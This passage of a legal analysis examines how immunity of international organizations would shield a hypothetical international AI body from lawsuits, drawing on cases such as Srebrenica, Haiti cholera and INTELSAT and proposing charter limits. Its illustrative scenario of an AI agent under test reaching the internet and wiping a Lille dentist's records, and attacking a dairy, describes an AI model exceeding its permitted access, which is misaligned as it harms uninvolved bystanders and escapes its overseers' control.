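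The programmers sued the agency in a German labour court. Under German law, if a firm hires out workers without official permission, the business that uses them can become their employer. The agency claimed immunity, and the programmers lost at three levels of court. They also asked the agency's council to waive immunity, which its treaty obliges it to do when immunity would impede justice and waiver would not harm the agency. The council refused in December 1992.

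The Strasbourg judges accepted that immunity has a legitimate purpose, because it protects organizations from interference by individual governments. They then asked whether immunity was a proportionate limit on the programmers' right to a court. They said one "material factor" was whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights".

The judges found that the programmers had two alternatives. They could have gone to the agency's appeals board, which the staff regulations described as independent and which could decide whether they counted as staff. They could also have sought damages from the firms that had hired them out. The court ruled unanimously for Germany, although the body that first screened the case had split 17 to 15.

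This was a generous application of the test, because nobody knew whether the appeals board would have heard claims from two men the agency had never employed, and by 1999 it was presumably too late to find out. The second alternative was a claim against a different party, and an AI body could make the same argument if a victim had a claim against the French company that resold its model.

The judges also refused to use the test to make an organization defend itself in national courts over employment conditions set by national labour law. The example organization would surely argue that the same reasoning applies to French law on AI safety, though employment is a much more internal matter than damage to outsiders.

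### No remedy at all

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army took Srebrenica, a town that the UN Security Council had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. A Dutch battalion of UN peacekeepers was too small and lightly armed to stop the attack. Relatives of the dead sued the Netherlands and the UN in a Dutch court. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2012 that the UN had absolute immunity, and the relatives then applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

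In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that relatives of people killed at Srebrenica had no other way to bring their claim against the UN, under either Dutch law or the UN's own rules. It still rejected their complaint. It held that immunity does not automatically breach the right to a court when no other remedy exists, and that the Netherlands was not to blame for the UN's failure to provide one. The allegation of genocide did not change the result.

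How much this weakened the 1999 test depends on which part of the reasoning one emphasizes. The judges' main concern was that national courts would otherwise judge military operations that the Security Council had authorized to keep the peace. That concern wouldn't apply to an AI laboratory's chatbot. But the judges didn't limit their statement about missing remedies to the Security Council, so any organization can quote it. The narrower reading, which confines the statement to such military operations, is better because a test of "reasonable alternative means" has little purpose if their absence makes no difference.

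### Belgium and the Netherlands

National judges have applied these rulings very differently. In *Siedler v. Western European Union*, a dismissed employee sued a European defence organization in Brussels. Like the space agency, the organization had an internal appeals commission, but the Brussels labour appeals court examined how the commission worked. The organization's governing council appointed the members for only two years, hearings were not public, nothing guaranteed that decisions would be published, and claimants couldn't object to a member who seemed biased. In 2003 the court decided that the commission was not an adequate substitute for a court and refused to recognize immunity. Belgium's highest civil court upheld the ruling in December 2009.

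Belgian judges do accept some internal procedures. Another Brussels labour court upheld NATO's immunity against a former worker who had not used its appeals board properly, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2013.

In the Dutch case, a company called Supreme Site Services supplied fuel to NATO's mission in Afghanistan and sued two NATO headquarters, one in the Dutch town of Brunssum, for money it said they still owed. It complained that it had no independent tribunal to go to, only a working group that decided when to release money from an account set aside for final bills. A trial court let the case proceed in 2017, but an appeals court reversed, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld immunity in December 2021.

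The difference in bargaining power helps reconcile the two results. Supreme was an experienced contractor with valuable business to offer and could have bargained for arbitration before it delivered any fuel, while an employee has much less power to change the staff rules. Still, a Belgian judge who examined the working group as closely as the court in *Siedler* examined the appeals commission would have found it hard to call the group independent.

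### What the substitutes have delivered

Among the alternative remedies, staff tribunals have the best record. The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff cases from CERN and many other organizations, has issued roughly 5,000 judgments and can order an organization to pay. In 2002, after pressure from the United States, the member states of the chemical weapons watchdog OPCW removed its director-general, José Bustani. The tribunal set aside the decision a year later and awarded him his lost salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in further damages. But the tribunal almost never holds oral hearings, and it offers no remedy to customers or bystanders.

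The tribunal that hears an organization's staff disputes can also be closed to job applicants. A disabled man in Germany applied for a job at the European Patent Office, which rejected him after a medical examination. The tribunal said it had no power to hear claims from outside applicants. The office then offered him arbitration, which he declined. In *Klausecker v. Germany* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that the offer was a reasonable alternative, even though it came after the dispute had begun.

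Contract arbitration works well for claimants who have a contract and can afford lawyers. Oyarzábal warned the International Law Commission in April 2026 that arbitration can be costly and complex. A losing party may also be unable to challenge the award in court. When a group of construction companies lost part of an arbitration against CERN and tried to challenge the award in Switzerland, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held in 1992 that CERN was immune. By providing arbitration, CERN had done what its agreement with Switzerland required.

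Courts may be less willing to uphold immunity when an organization agrees to arbitrate and then refuses. In 1998 the Paris Court of Appeal would not let UNESCO use immunity to avoid appointing an arbitrator under a consultant's contract. The court reasoned that the consultant would otherwise have had nowhere to bring his claim.

Complaint offices are open to a much wider group, but they provide the least relief. The International Finance Corporation requires its borrowers to follow environmental and social standards that are usually stricter than local law, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. People who think a project has violated these standards can complain to the corporation's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, whose audit criticized the corporation's supervision of the Gujarat loan. The fishermen got an independent finding in their favour without a contract or a court, but the office had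 no power to order compensation, and its finding did not make the corporation pay them. An AI body could easily set up a similar office to investigate accidents, and it would be worth having, but it would be a poor reason for a court to dismiss a victim's lawsuit.

### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010, sewage from a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers got into a river in central Haiti and started a cholera epidemic. Nearly 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill. Section 29 of the UN's convention required it to provide a way to settle private-law disputes, and its agreement with Haiti required a claims commission, which the UN never set up.

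About 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in November 2011. In February 2013 the UN told them the claims were "not receivable" under section 29, because considering them would involve reviewing political and policy matters. It did not offer arbitration or another forum.

The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not rely on its immunity while ignoring the duty that came with it. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the case. The court found nothing in the convention that made immunity from suit depend on compliance with section 29. On this view, the UN owes the duty to the states that joined the convention, so those states can complain if it doesn't comply, but individual Haitian victims can't.

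That reading fits the text, which puts the two provisions in separate articles and doesn't connect them. It also means the organization can decide for itself which claims count as private and face no legal consequence in an American court if it decides wrongly.

In December 2016, under heavy public criticism, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected. By early 2020 the UN's fund for the plan had raised only about $21 million, or roughly $26 for each person who had fallen ill, and had spent far less. The claimants had asked for $100,000 for each death. The UN chose community projects over payments to individual victims.

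### The Organization of American States

In return for full immunity in the United States, the Organization of American States made a promise that is more precise than section 29. The promise covers any dispute that a US court could have heard against a foreign government. The organization can't avoid the duty by calling a dispute political, because the FSIA defines which disputes are covered.

The bargain has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't help people whose claims the FSIA would exclude, so someone in France harmed by a model running in France would probably get nothing from it. Second, the organization made its promise to the United States. If it broke that promise, a US judge following *Georges* would probably still dismiss a supplier's case, unless the agreement made immunity conditional on providing a forum. One extra sentence in the agreement could add that condition.

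### The International Law Commission's draft

The commission's draft guidelines borrow the phrase "reasonable alternative means" from the European Court of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee. According to Fife, guideline 11 calls for wider access to courts or such alternatives. It gives arbitration and administrative tribunals as examples, and the drafters thought the wording broad enough to include an ombudsperson. The means an organization chooses must be effective and must not amount to "arbitrariness or denial of justice".

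The draft goes further than section 29 in one respect, because its duty to provide for settlement is not limited to contracts and other private-law disputes. Under the draft, the UN could not have disposed of the Haitian claims just by calling them political. Under guideline 8, the choice of procedure should also take account of any disparity between the parties. This could favour the organization too, for example in a dispute between a small AI body and a very large cloud company.

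The draft is vague on the hardest question. Some members of the drafting committee wanted a separate approach for each kind of claim, but the text only recommends that at least one reasonable alternative be available. An organization that offered excellent arbitration for contract claims but no remedy for bystanders might say that it had complied. The guidelines also don't specify what a national judge should do when there is no alternative. Members disagreed over whether immunity "should" or "shall" be respected and settled on "is to be respected". Fife said the committee did not mean to suggest that organizations had to waive immunity.

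Governments can still press for changes. At the UN in 2024, Guatemala said that immunity must never set aside access to justice, one of several similar comments that Reinisch collected. The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that the commission adopted the commentaries to all 12 guidelines on 23 July. The General Assembly's legal committee met from 26 to 28 October to discuss the commission's work, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The final guidelines will still be recommendations, but a judge looking for guidance may well cite them.

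### A dentist in Lille

Suppose staff at the example organization's French data centre are testing an AI agent when it gets onto the internet and wipes the records of a dental practice in Lille. The dentist loses €90,000. She has never dealt with the organization, and its agreement with France gives it immunity from suit.

She could argue that wiping her records was not part of the organization's functions. That argument would probably fail, because testing agents is part of its work and an accident during official work normally still counts as official. Her better argument is that she has no other remedy.

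French case law helps the dentist somewhat. In 2005 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, refused to let the African Development Bank claim immunity against an employee it had dismissed, because the bank had no tribunal for such disputes at the time. The court called this a denial of justice, which gave French courts jurisdiction as long as the case had a connection with France. The decision rested on French public policy, so the later Srebrenica ruling doesn't necessarily weaken it. The dentist's claim has an obvious connection with France. The organization would reply that the 2005 case concerned employment, and no ruling clearly extends it to an accident caused by an AI model.

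If the French court did extend it, the organization would have to offer a procedure the dentist could start herself. A staff tribunal or arbitration reserved for customers wouldn't count. The people deciding her claim would have to be independent of the organization and have the power to make it pay, and the procedure couldn't cost more than her €90,000 claim. The treaty behind *Waite and Kennedy* lets a member state take the space agency to arbitration over damage the agency causes. A similar clause would let France act for the dentist, but the French government would decide whether to do so.

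The agreement might instead copy CERN's treaty with France, which requires arbitration of non-contractual disputes but lets CERN choose the form. The judge would then have to decide whether the form the organization chose was adequate. The judge would probably accept a panel on which each side chose one member and those two chose a third, but would probably reject three arbitrators picked by the organization's director, at least if the judge looked as closely as the Belgian court did in *Siedler*.

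These predictions assume that the French court applies its 2005 reasoning to accidents.

| What the organization offers the dentist | Likely response of a French court |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Hears the case |
| A complaint office that can investigate but not award money | Hears the case |
| A request that France bring a claim for her | Uncertain; more likely to hear the case if France has refused |
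| Arbitration offered after she sues, on fair and affordable terms | Probably declines the case, following *Klausecker* |
| A standing independent tribunal open to bystanders | Declines the case |

Even if the organization made no preparations, it can therefore easily avoid the court case by offering her fair arbitration once she sues, and it would be foolish not to. She could use the 2005 ruling to argue that the offer came too late, since the French court looked at what was available when the dispute arose, but a judge would be reluctant to find a denial of justice if she could soon have a fair hearing.

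If the French courts refused to hear a claimant's case and she had no adequate alternative, she could complain to the European Court of Human Rights. If she won, any compensation would come from France, not the international organization. Waite and Kennedy waited more than four years for that court's judgment.

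## Collecting a judgment, and suing members or contractors instead

Suppose the Ohio hospital group wins its case, and a federal judge in Virginia orders the example organization to pay $40 million. If the defendant were a company that refused to pay, the group could have the court seize the money in the company's bank account or send marshals to take its equipment. The group must first overcome the organization's immunity from execution, which has narrower exceptions than immunity from suit.

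The organization might pay anyway, since it earns $200 million a year from customers who would notice if it ignored a judgment. A claimant who doubts it will pay should look for other defendants early. In the leading case on member states, the court refused to make them pay an organization's debts. Contractors have much less protection, especially after two Supreme Court decisions in 2026.

### What the hospital group could seize

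Section 1609 of the FSIA, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *28 U.S.C. § 1609*, makes a foreign state's property in the United States immune from attachment (a court's hold on property for a creditor) and from execution, unless the next two sections provide otherwise. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice described the usual test for overcoming this immunity as requiring both that the state use the property for a commercial activity in the United States and that the case fit a listed exception.

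The exceptions in OpenJurist's *28 USC 1610* include waiver and property "used for the commercial activity upon which the claim is based". The example organization has not waived its immunity, so the hospital group would rely on the second exception. It would have been better off with an arbitration award, because a separate exception covers judgments that confirm such awards and requires no link between the property and the claim.

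The organization would also have months to ship its chips to France before the group could seize them. The FSIA doesn't let a creditor freeze a foreign state's property before judgment without an explicit waiver, and after judgment the creditor must usually wait a reasonable time and get the court's permission before seizing it.

These rules very probably apply to an organization under the IOIA. Section 2(b) gives it the same immunity from "every form of judicial process" as a foreign government has, and seizing property for a creditor is a judicial process. The organization would cite section 2(c), which protects its property from "confiscation" without exceptions. But confiscation usually means taking property without compensation, whereas a seizure for a creditor reduces the organization's debt. Section 2(b) also lets an organization waive its immunity by contract, and a lender would gain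 little from that waiver if section 2(c) still stopped the lender from collecting.

Section 1611 also supports the hospital group's reading. According to OpenJurist's *28 USC 1611*, it bars any court process against an IOIA organization's property that would impede the "disbursement of funds to, or on the order of, a foreign state". The rule typically applies when a government's creditor tries to intercept a World Bank loan to that government. Congress made it apply "notwithstanding" section 1610, which suggests Congress thought section 1610 could otherwise reach an organization's property. But the rule could hurt the hospital group if the organization refunds unspent dues to its members from its main US account, because the organization could argue that emptying the account would impede the refunds.

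The chips in Virginia are probably the group's best target. If used accelerators sold for $20,000 each, the group would need 2,000 of the 50,000. It would have to show that those chips had served paying customers, and the organization might claim that the records showing this are protected as archives. The outcome could depend on how the organization schedules its computing. If it spreads customers' queries across the whole data centre, nearly every chip has done some commercial work. If it keeps 5,000 chips for customers and 45,000 for members' research, the group can probably reach only the 5,000, which would be enough. Marshals might need to search the building for the right machines, which section 2(c) forbids, but a judge could order the organization to hand them over.

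The weights meet the same test, because the organization used them to serve the hospitals, but they would be hard to sell. If the organization only has a licence, a buyer at auction might get the drives but no right to run the model. If it owns the weights, it could keep using its copy in France, so the buyer would not have exclusive use of the model. A judge might also hesitate to auction a powerful model to the highest bidder.

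Whether a creditor can collect from a US bank account depends on what the organization spends the money on. In *Connecticut Bank of Commerce v. Republic of Congo* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that courts should consider what a state uses property for and ignore how the state obtained it. A creditor can probably collect from an account that pays the electricity bill for the customer service, but probably not from one that pays for council meetings, even if the money in both came from customers' fees. Many accounts pay for both kinds of expense, and federal judges in Washington disagreed about embassy accounts of this kind, allowing a creditor to reach Tanzania's in 1980 and protecting Liberia's in 1987.

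The hospital group could try to collect the fees that other customers owe the organization, since those customers are ordinary US companies and a court can order them to pay the group instead. The creditor in the Congo case similarly sought royalties that oil companies in Texas owed the Congolese government. The Fifth Circuit's test makes this difficult because the organization hasn't yet used an unpaid fee for anything. The hospital group could answer that charging fees is the whole point of selling access, and that the fees come from the same business as the broken contract. That is a decent argument, but the wording of the test favors the organization.

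None of this would reach assets in France or Switzerland. The group would need a court there to recognize the US judgment, and would then face the immunity in the host-state agreement.

### The Jerusalem tax ruling

A host government, unlike a private creditor, can change the law. On 14 October 2026 the Jerusalem District Court ordered Bank Leumi to transfer about NIS 11 million ($3 million) from the account of UNRWA, a UN agency, to the city for unpaid property taxes, according to The Yeshiva World's *UNRWA ACCOUNT TARGETED*. A year earlier, a judge in New York had found UNRWA immune from a US lawsuit, as Transnational Litigation Blog reported.

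The taxes were for 2024 and 2025 on two properties, an office compound in Ma'alot Dafna and a school campus in Tsur Baher. UNRWA had been exempt for decades. According to The New Arab, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, adopted laws from October 2024 that ended the country's cooperation agreement with UNRWA and ordered it to stop operating in areas under Israeli control, including East Jerusalem. The city then began collecting the taxes.

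Bank Leumi froze the account in February 2024 over concerns about terrorist financing. The city obtained an attachment order in August 2025, and the bank asked the court what to do with the money.

Judge Haya Zandberg held that UNRWA's protections came from a 1967 agreement and ended with it, and that international commitments don't override explicit Knesset legislation. She also found that UNRWA had missed its chance to dispute the taxes, because it had written to the foreign ministry but never filed a formal objection or appeal. The attorney general had not asserted immunity for it. She ruled that the ban on UNRWA's work didn't excuse it from paying for municipal services, and that sending the money directly to the city would not give it to UNRWA. The Yeshiva World's report, published the same evening, mentions no appeal.

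The weak point in this reasoning is the UN's 1946 convention, which Israel joined in 1949 and which protects UN property from execution even without a separate agreement. A later statute may well prevail over a treaty inside Israel, as it can in the United States, but Israel remains bound by the treaty. Whether UNRWA owed the tax doesn't matter here either, because immunity from execution protects debtors who do owe money.

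A year before the ruling, the International Court of Justice (2025) issued an advisory opinion on Israel's obligations toward the UN, but it did not decide whether Israel had broken them. UNRWA's spokesman, Jonathan Fowler, told UN News (2026) that the opinion had restated Israel's duty to help the agency operate and not to hinder it.

In December 2025, without waiting for the court, the city's tax collectors entered UNRWA's East Jerusalem compound over the same debt, as Al-Monitor (2025) reported. UNRWA had not used the building since the start of that year. According to a UN statement quoted by JNS, officials forced their way in with trucks and forklifts, cut communications and took furniture and IT equipment. That month the Knesset passed an amendment that expressly allowed property seizures and utility cuts. The rights groups Adalah and Gisha had challenged the laws in Israel's Supreme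 Court, but withdrew the case because they expected a damaging ruling.

UNRWA is an extreme case, since Israel accuses it of ties to Hamas and wants it gone. A government that had invited an AI laboratory to its territory would start out friendlier, but the two could still fall out over a powerful model. Every institution that could have protected UNRWA's money in Jerusalem was Israeli, and the example organization would depend in the same way on US banks, courts and officials in Virginia. It could keep its cash in several countries and a copy of its weights in each data centre, but it couldn't quickly move a building or 50,000 chips.

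### Can the members be made to pay?

If a creditor cannot reach any of the organization's money, it may be tempted to sue the 12 member states instead. Creditors of the International Tin Council tried this after the council collapsed.

The council's members were 23 states and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. It kept the price of tin up by buying tin whenever the price fell, increasingly with borrowed money. In October 1985 it ran out of money and credit, owing banks and metal brokers roughly £900 million. Some of these creditors sued the members in London, and the case reached the House of Lords as *J.H. Rayner v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1989).

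The creditors argued that the council was only a name for its members acting together, so the contracts were the members' own. They argued in the alternative that the council had signed as the members' agent, or that international law made the members liable when the council couldn't pay. The Lords rejected all three arguments. A UK order had given the council the legal capacities of a corporation, so the council alone had made the contracts, and English law doesn't make a corporation's members pay its debts unless a statute says so. The judges found no clear rule of international law that made the members liable. They also refused to enforce duties under the tin treaty, because Parliament had never made it part of English law.

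The result was harsh on the creditors, since the members had controlled the council and it had borrowed to carry out their policy. But the creditors had chosen to lend to a body with its own legal personality, and some could presumably have asked for government guarantees. The members settled in 1990 for about £180 million.

A US judge doesn't have to follow the Lords, but US company law also separates a corporation from its owners. The 11 foreign members would also have their own immunity under the FSIA. So the hospital group would probably lose unless a member had guaranteed the contract. Similarly, under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations, a member is responsible for an organization's wrongful act if the member accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on it.

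The commission added a rule that a state is also responsible if it evades an international obligation by causing an organization to do something that would have breached the obligation if the state had done it. This rule fits AI transfers rather well. If a member had promised by treaty not to build a certain kind of model and then got the example organization to build it, the other parties to the treaty could complain, but the hospital group couldn't use the rule to collect a debt.

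Member states remain liable for their own actions. Relatives of the Srebrenica victims could not sue the UN, but in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom its soldiers had not let stay in their base. The court estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of survival if they had stayed, so it limited the state's liability to 10% of the damage.

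That ruling might help the dentist in Lille. If the engineers who ran the agent were French civil servants on loan who still took orders from the French government, she could argue that France had wiped her records. If they took orders from the organization, a court would be more likely to attribute the accident to the organization.

### Contractors don't inherit immunity

A company that hosts the organization's logs or operates its chips might claim to share its client's immunity. The spyware maker NSO, a private Israeli company, tried this when WhatsApp sued it in California. WhatsApp alleged that NSO had sent malware through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 mobile devices, and NSO replied that it was acting for foreign governments. The Ninth Circuit held in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (2021) that the FSIA defines which entities can claim foreign sovereign immunity and that a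 company outside the definition can't claim it at all.

NSO argued in the lawsuit that the code for its Pegasus spyware was a state secret, but WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk say they won that dispute, which opened up discovery. WhatsApp won on liability in late 2024 and a jury awarded damages in 2025, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The judge later cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO appealed.

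Federal judges in Virginia are bound by the Fourth Circuit, not the Ninth. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit held that a US security company was immune for following Saudi Arabia's orders not to promote a female guard. A contractor at the Virginia data centre would cite that case. But the Fourth Circuit drew on rules for US government contractors, and the Supreme Court read those rules narrowly in two decisions in 2026.

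Detainees sued GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, saying it made them clean without pay under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. GEO claimed "derivative sovereign immunity" under *Yearsley* (1940), in which a family lost its suit against a government contractor whose dikes in the Missouri River had washed away almost 100 acres of its farm. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held on 25 February 2026 that *Yearsley* provides a defence, not an immunity. It protects a contractor only if the government validly authorized the work and the contractor stayed within its instructions. Justice Kagan also restated the general rule that a government's immunity does not pass to its agents.

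In the second case, the US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a man who worked for a Fluor subcontractor carried out a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan. Army investigators blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's failure to supervise him as base rules required. An injured soldier sued Fluor, and the Court held 6–3 that federal law did not block his negligence claims, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did.

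Justice Thomas repeated an air-conditioner example from an older case. If the government specifies how much cooling it wants but not how to build the unit, state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature. A contract to run AI tests could easily leave the same kind of gap. If the example organization tells a data-centre operator to finish a test by Friday but leaves network security to the operator, the dairy could sue the operator over that security.

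An operator that followed detailed instructions would have a better defence, though probably a weaker one than the contractor had in *Yearsley*. There, the US government had the legal right to flood the land and passed that right to the contractor. The example organization has no right to break into a dairy's computers, so it can't give the operator one. The IOIA doesn't help the operator much either, because it protects organizations and their officers and employees but doesn't mention contractors. *Butters* looks vulnerable after the two 2026 rulings, but neither involved a foreign government's contractor, and the Fourth Circuit hasn't overruled it.

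A laboratory that a member lends to the organization keeps whatever immunity it already had. A French state laboratory could rely on the FSIA, while a private university in Virginia would have no immunity. Scientists on loan might qualify for staff immunity if the Secretary of State accepted them as the organization's employees, but their immunity would not cover the laboratory that sent them.

### Choosing a defendant

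These choices assume that the organization has only IOIA immunity in the United States and a CERN-style agreement in France.

| Claimant | Defendant to try first | What a court probably couldn't order that defendant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio hospital group | The organization, since nobody else promised it the service | Pay from property outside the FSIA's exceptions |
| Novelist | The original developer | Delete the organization's copy of the weights |
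| Ohio dairy | The company operating the Virginia data centre, if its staff ran or supervised the test | Change or delete the agent |
| Kenyan water company | Any firm that connected the model to the pumps | Correct the model |
| Dentist in Lille | France, if its officials controlled the test; otherwise any French contractor that ran it | Hand over the organization's files |

Suing a contractor is a better way to recover money than to control what the organization does with the agent. A judge could forbid the data-centre operator to run another test without proper network security, but the agent remains the organization's property even on the operator's machines. The organization could also move the work to another company or to France.

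A contractor that understands this risk will ask the organization to promise to cover its losses. If the contractor has to pay the dairy $3 million, it can claim the money back under its contract, in arbitration or in court under the commercial activity exception. The organization would then bear the cost without the dairy having sued it. A small contractor without such a promise or insurance may be unable to pay the dairy.

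## How states can limit the immunity in advance

States can write an organization's charter, and the US President can write its designation, so that victims such as the Ohio dairy keep a remedy. In the dairy's case, both documents were signed years before the attack. States have the most influence while the organization still needs their signatures. All the founding members must accept the charter, each host must accept its own host-state agreement, and Congress and the President control the organization's position in US law.

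The closest precedent is INTELSAT, which ran an international satellite network from the 1960s. Governments put a new commercial technology under an international organization, gave the organization immunities in stages, heard complaints from its competitors and finally turned the business into a private company.

### INTELSAT's immunities and its competitors

In 1962, Congress created COMSAT, a private company with public shareholders, to represent the United States in a planned worldwide commercial satellite system. The United States and ten other countries founded INTELSAT two years later. INTELSAT had 119 members, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (Newman, 1991). Each member chose a "signatory", usually a telecommunications company, to invest in the network, according to GAO, the audit office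 of Congress. COMSAT was the American signatory.

INTELSAT's governing bodies set its prices and also reviewed plans for competing international networks, asking whether a new one might do INTELSAT "significant economic harm". An AI body would have the same conflict of interest if it sold access to its own model while deciding which companies could train larger ones.

The United States was cautious about giving INTELSAT immunity at first. *Executive Order 11718* (Nixon, 1973) let it make contracts and gave it tax and customs privileges, but left out the IOIA's immunity from suit and search. *Executive Order 11966* (Ford, 1977) gave it all the IOIA's privileges and immunities, backdated to 24 November 1976, when INTELSAT's headquarters agreement with the United States took effect.

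An INTELSAT purchasing officer sued for wrongful dismissal six weeks after Ford signed the order, arguing that it couldn't bar a claim that had arisen earlier. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals ruled against him in *Weidner v. International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1978), holding that the date of filing determines whether immunity applies. A person harmed by an AI body before it is designated could likewise lose a good claim by filing after the designation.

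By contrast, the other members' 1978 protocol gave INTELSAT no immunity for its commercial activities. The Irish Statute Book's *International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (ITSO) (Privileges and Immunities) Order 2006* (2006) reprints the protocol.

PanAmSat, which owned the first commercial international satellite outside INTELSAT, brought the main challenge in the US courts. It sued COMSAT under antitrust law, alleging that COMSAT and other signatories had passed a resolution to boycott competing systems, delayed the reviews those systems needed, set prices without regard to cost and bought up spare satellite capacity.

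The headquarters agreement protected "the representatives of the Parties and of the Signatories" from suits over their official acts. PanAmSat argued that this meant the people who attended meetings, not the companies that sent them. Newman conceded that the argument had some force but rejected it. He thought it would be odd to protect INTELSAT, its member governments and the people at the meetings but not COMSAT, and he doubted that Congress wanted COMSAT to follow government instructions "at its own antitrust peril".

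COMSAT also sold American phone companies their access to the network, and the court held that it had no immunity in that role. PanAmSat could rewrite its complaint to cover only that business. According to the Second Circuit, the trial judge later ruled for COMSAT and held that its part in the boycott resolution was immune from discovery and could not be used as evidence.

The case shows the risk of letting a company represent a state on an AI body's council. If a US developer represented the United States and voted to keep a competitor from training a model, a clause like INTELSAT's could shield the developer from antitrust liability for that vote. The charter should confine the immunity to individual delegates or require delegates to be government officials.

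Congress ended the arrangement with the ORBIT Act of March 2000, whose stated purpose was a fully competitive satellite market. According to the U.S. Code, the Act set a deadline of 1 April 2001 for privatizing INTELSAT and barred the successor company from inheriting any immunity. Until then, the federal communications regulator had to refuse INTELSAT licences for additional services, and the United States had to oppose its applications for new orbital positions. INTELSAT transferred its assets to a company on 18 July 2001. A treaty organization, ITSO, survived, and Ireland gave it INTELSAT's old immunities in 2006.

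### A conditional US designation

The State Department reviews applications for designation before the President signs an order, so a negotiator should settle any limits or conditions with the department before the organization applies.

INTERPOL is the best-known example. Reagan (1983) designated it but withheld section 2(c), which protects property and archives, along with several tax, customs and staff privileges. INTERPOL still got the immunity from suit it had wanted. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit had ruled that a man could sue it in Washington, and INTERPOL feared more suits from people who said it had circulated false information about them.

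INTERPOL gave up very little by accepting these limits, because it had nothing in the United States to search. Five months earlier, the Justice Department's legal opinion *Designation of Interpol as a Public International Organization* (1983) had noted that INTERPOL had no office, staff, property or archives there.

Reagan (1982) is a less famous order but a better precedent for a data centre in Virginia. It designated the International Food Policy Research Institute, headquartered in Washington, but withheld immunity from suit and search, the inviolability of archives and staff immunity. The institute depended on donors, so it had less bargaining power than a body of 12 governments would. But the order shows that a President can designate an organization and still leave both it and its files open to US courts.

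If the President withheld only section 2(c) from the example organization, the FBI could search the Virginia data centre with an ordinary warrant, and the novelist could subpoena the index of training data once she overcame the organization's immunity from suit.

The President could also make immunity conditional on the organization offering outsiders another remedy. In 1983 the Justice Department knew of no designation with such a condition and found no sign that Congress had contemplated one. Still, the statute lets the President "condition" any immunity, and its text does not rule this condition out. The order should specify that if the organization breaks the condition, it loses immunity from suit for that claim. Otherwise a judge might leave the matter to the President.

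Limits of this kind can disappear quickly. *Executive Order 13524* (Obama, 2009) removed the remaining exceptions to INTERPOL's immunity in a single sentence, without a vote in Congress. By then INTERPOL had an office in New York that could otherwise have been searched. Congress can prevent such a reversal by writing the limits into the law that authorizes US participation.

A treaty can also undo the limits in an executive order. The INTERPOL order and both INTELSAT orders either did not mention immunities from other sources or expressly preserved them. If the example organization's charter copied the UN convention and US courts applied it directly, the treaty would restore whatever immunity the President had withheld. The charter therefore has to contain the same limits as the order.

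### Naming the courts in the charter

A charter clause that allows lawsuits binds the organization in every member state, and no President can cancel it alone. The World Bank's charter permits suits in countries where the Bank has an office, has appointed an agent to accept court papers, or has issued or guaranteed securities. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention goes further for the Enterprise, a planned seabed mining business that would belong to the International Seabed Authority. Article 13 of its Annex IV also permits suits in member states where the Enterprise has contracted for goods or services or otherwise engages in commercial activity.

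The seabed clause is the better model for an AI body because it allows lawsuits wherever the body does business. If the example organization sold access in Germany without having an office or issuing bonds there, a German customer could still sue it in Germany. Both texts, unlike the UN convention, protect assets from seizure only until a court gives final judgment. The same article of the seabed treaty requires the Enterprise and its staff to respect local laws. The Enterprise has never mined on its own, so courts have had no occasion to apply these seabed rules.

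Many plaintiffs have been unable to rely on the World Bank's clause because US judges have read such waivers to cover mainly customers and lenders. The judges relied on the fact that the clause does not specify who may sue. States can fill this gap with a charter that allows suits by "any person, whether or not that person has a contract with the Organization".

The designation should also say that it does not affect the charter's clause on lawsuits. When President Ford designated the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries in 1977, his order said it would not affect the lawsuit provision in the fund's charter, article VIII, section 3. A similar phrase would stop an AI body from arguing that its US immunity had replaced the clause in its charter.

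### Exceptions, a duty to waive and insurance

Many European organizations have immunity with a short list of exceptions. *The European Space Agency (Immunities and Privileges) Order 1978* allows suits against the agency in Britain over accidents involving its vehicles and over the enforcement of certain arbitration awards. A 2020 British order for an international observatory has a similar list, in a part headed *Immunities, privileges, reliefs and exemptions of the Observatory*.

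These exceptions are easy for members to accept because each covers a familiar kind of claim, but they become outdated. An exception written in 1978 for car accidents gives no remedy to a dentist whose records an AI agent has wiped. An AI charter could replace "motor vehicle" with "computer system belonging to or operated on behalf of the Organization", which would cover the dentist and the dairy without making a judge decide where an agent acted.

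Under ESA's *Privileges and immunities*, the space agency's council must also waive immunity in some cases. But the council decides when this duty applies, and it refused to waive immunity in the case of the two programmers in Darmstadt.

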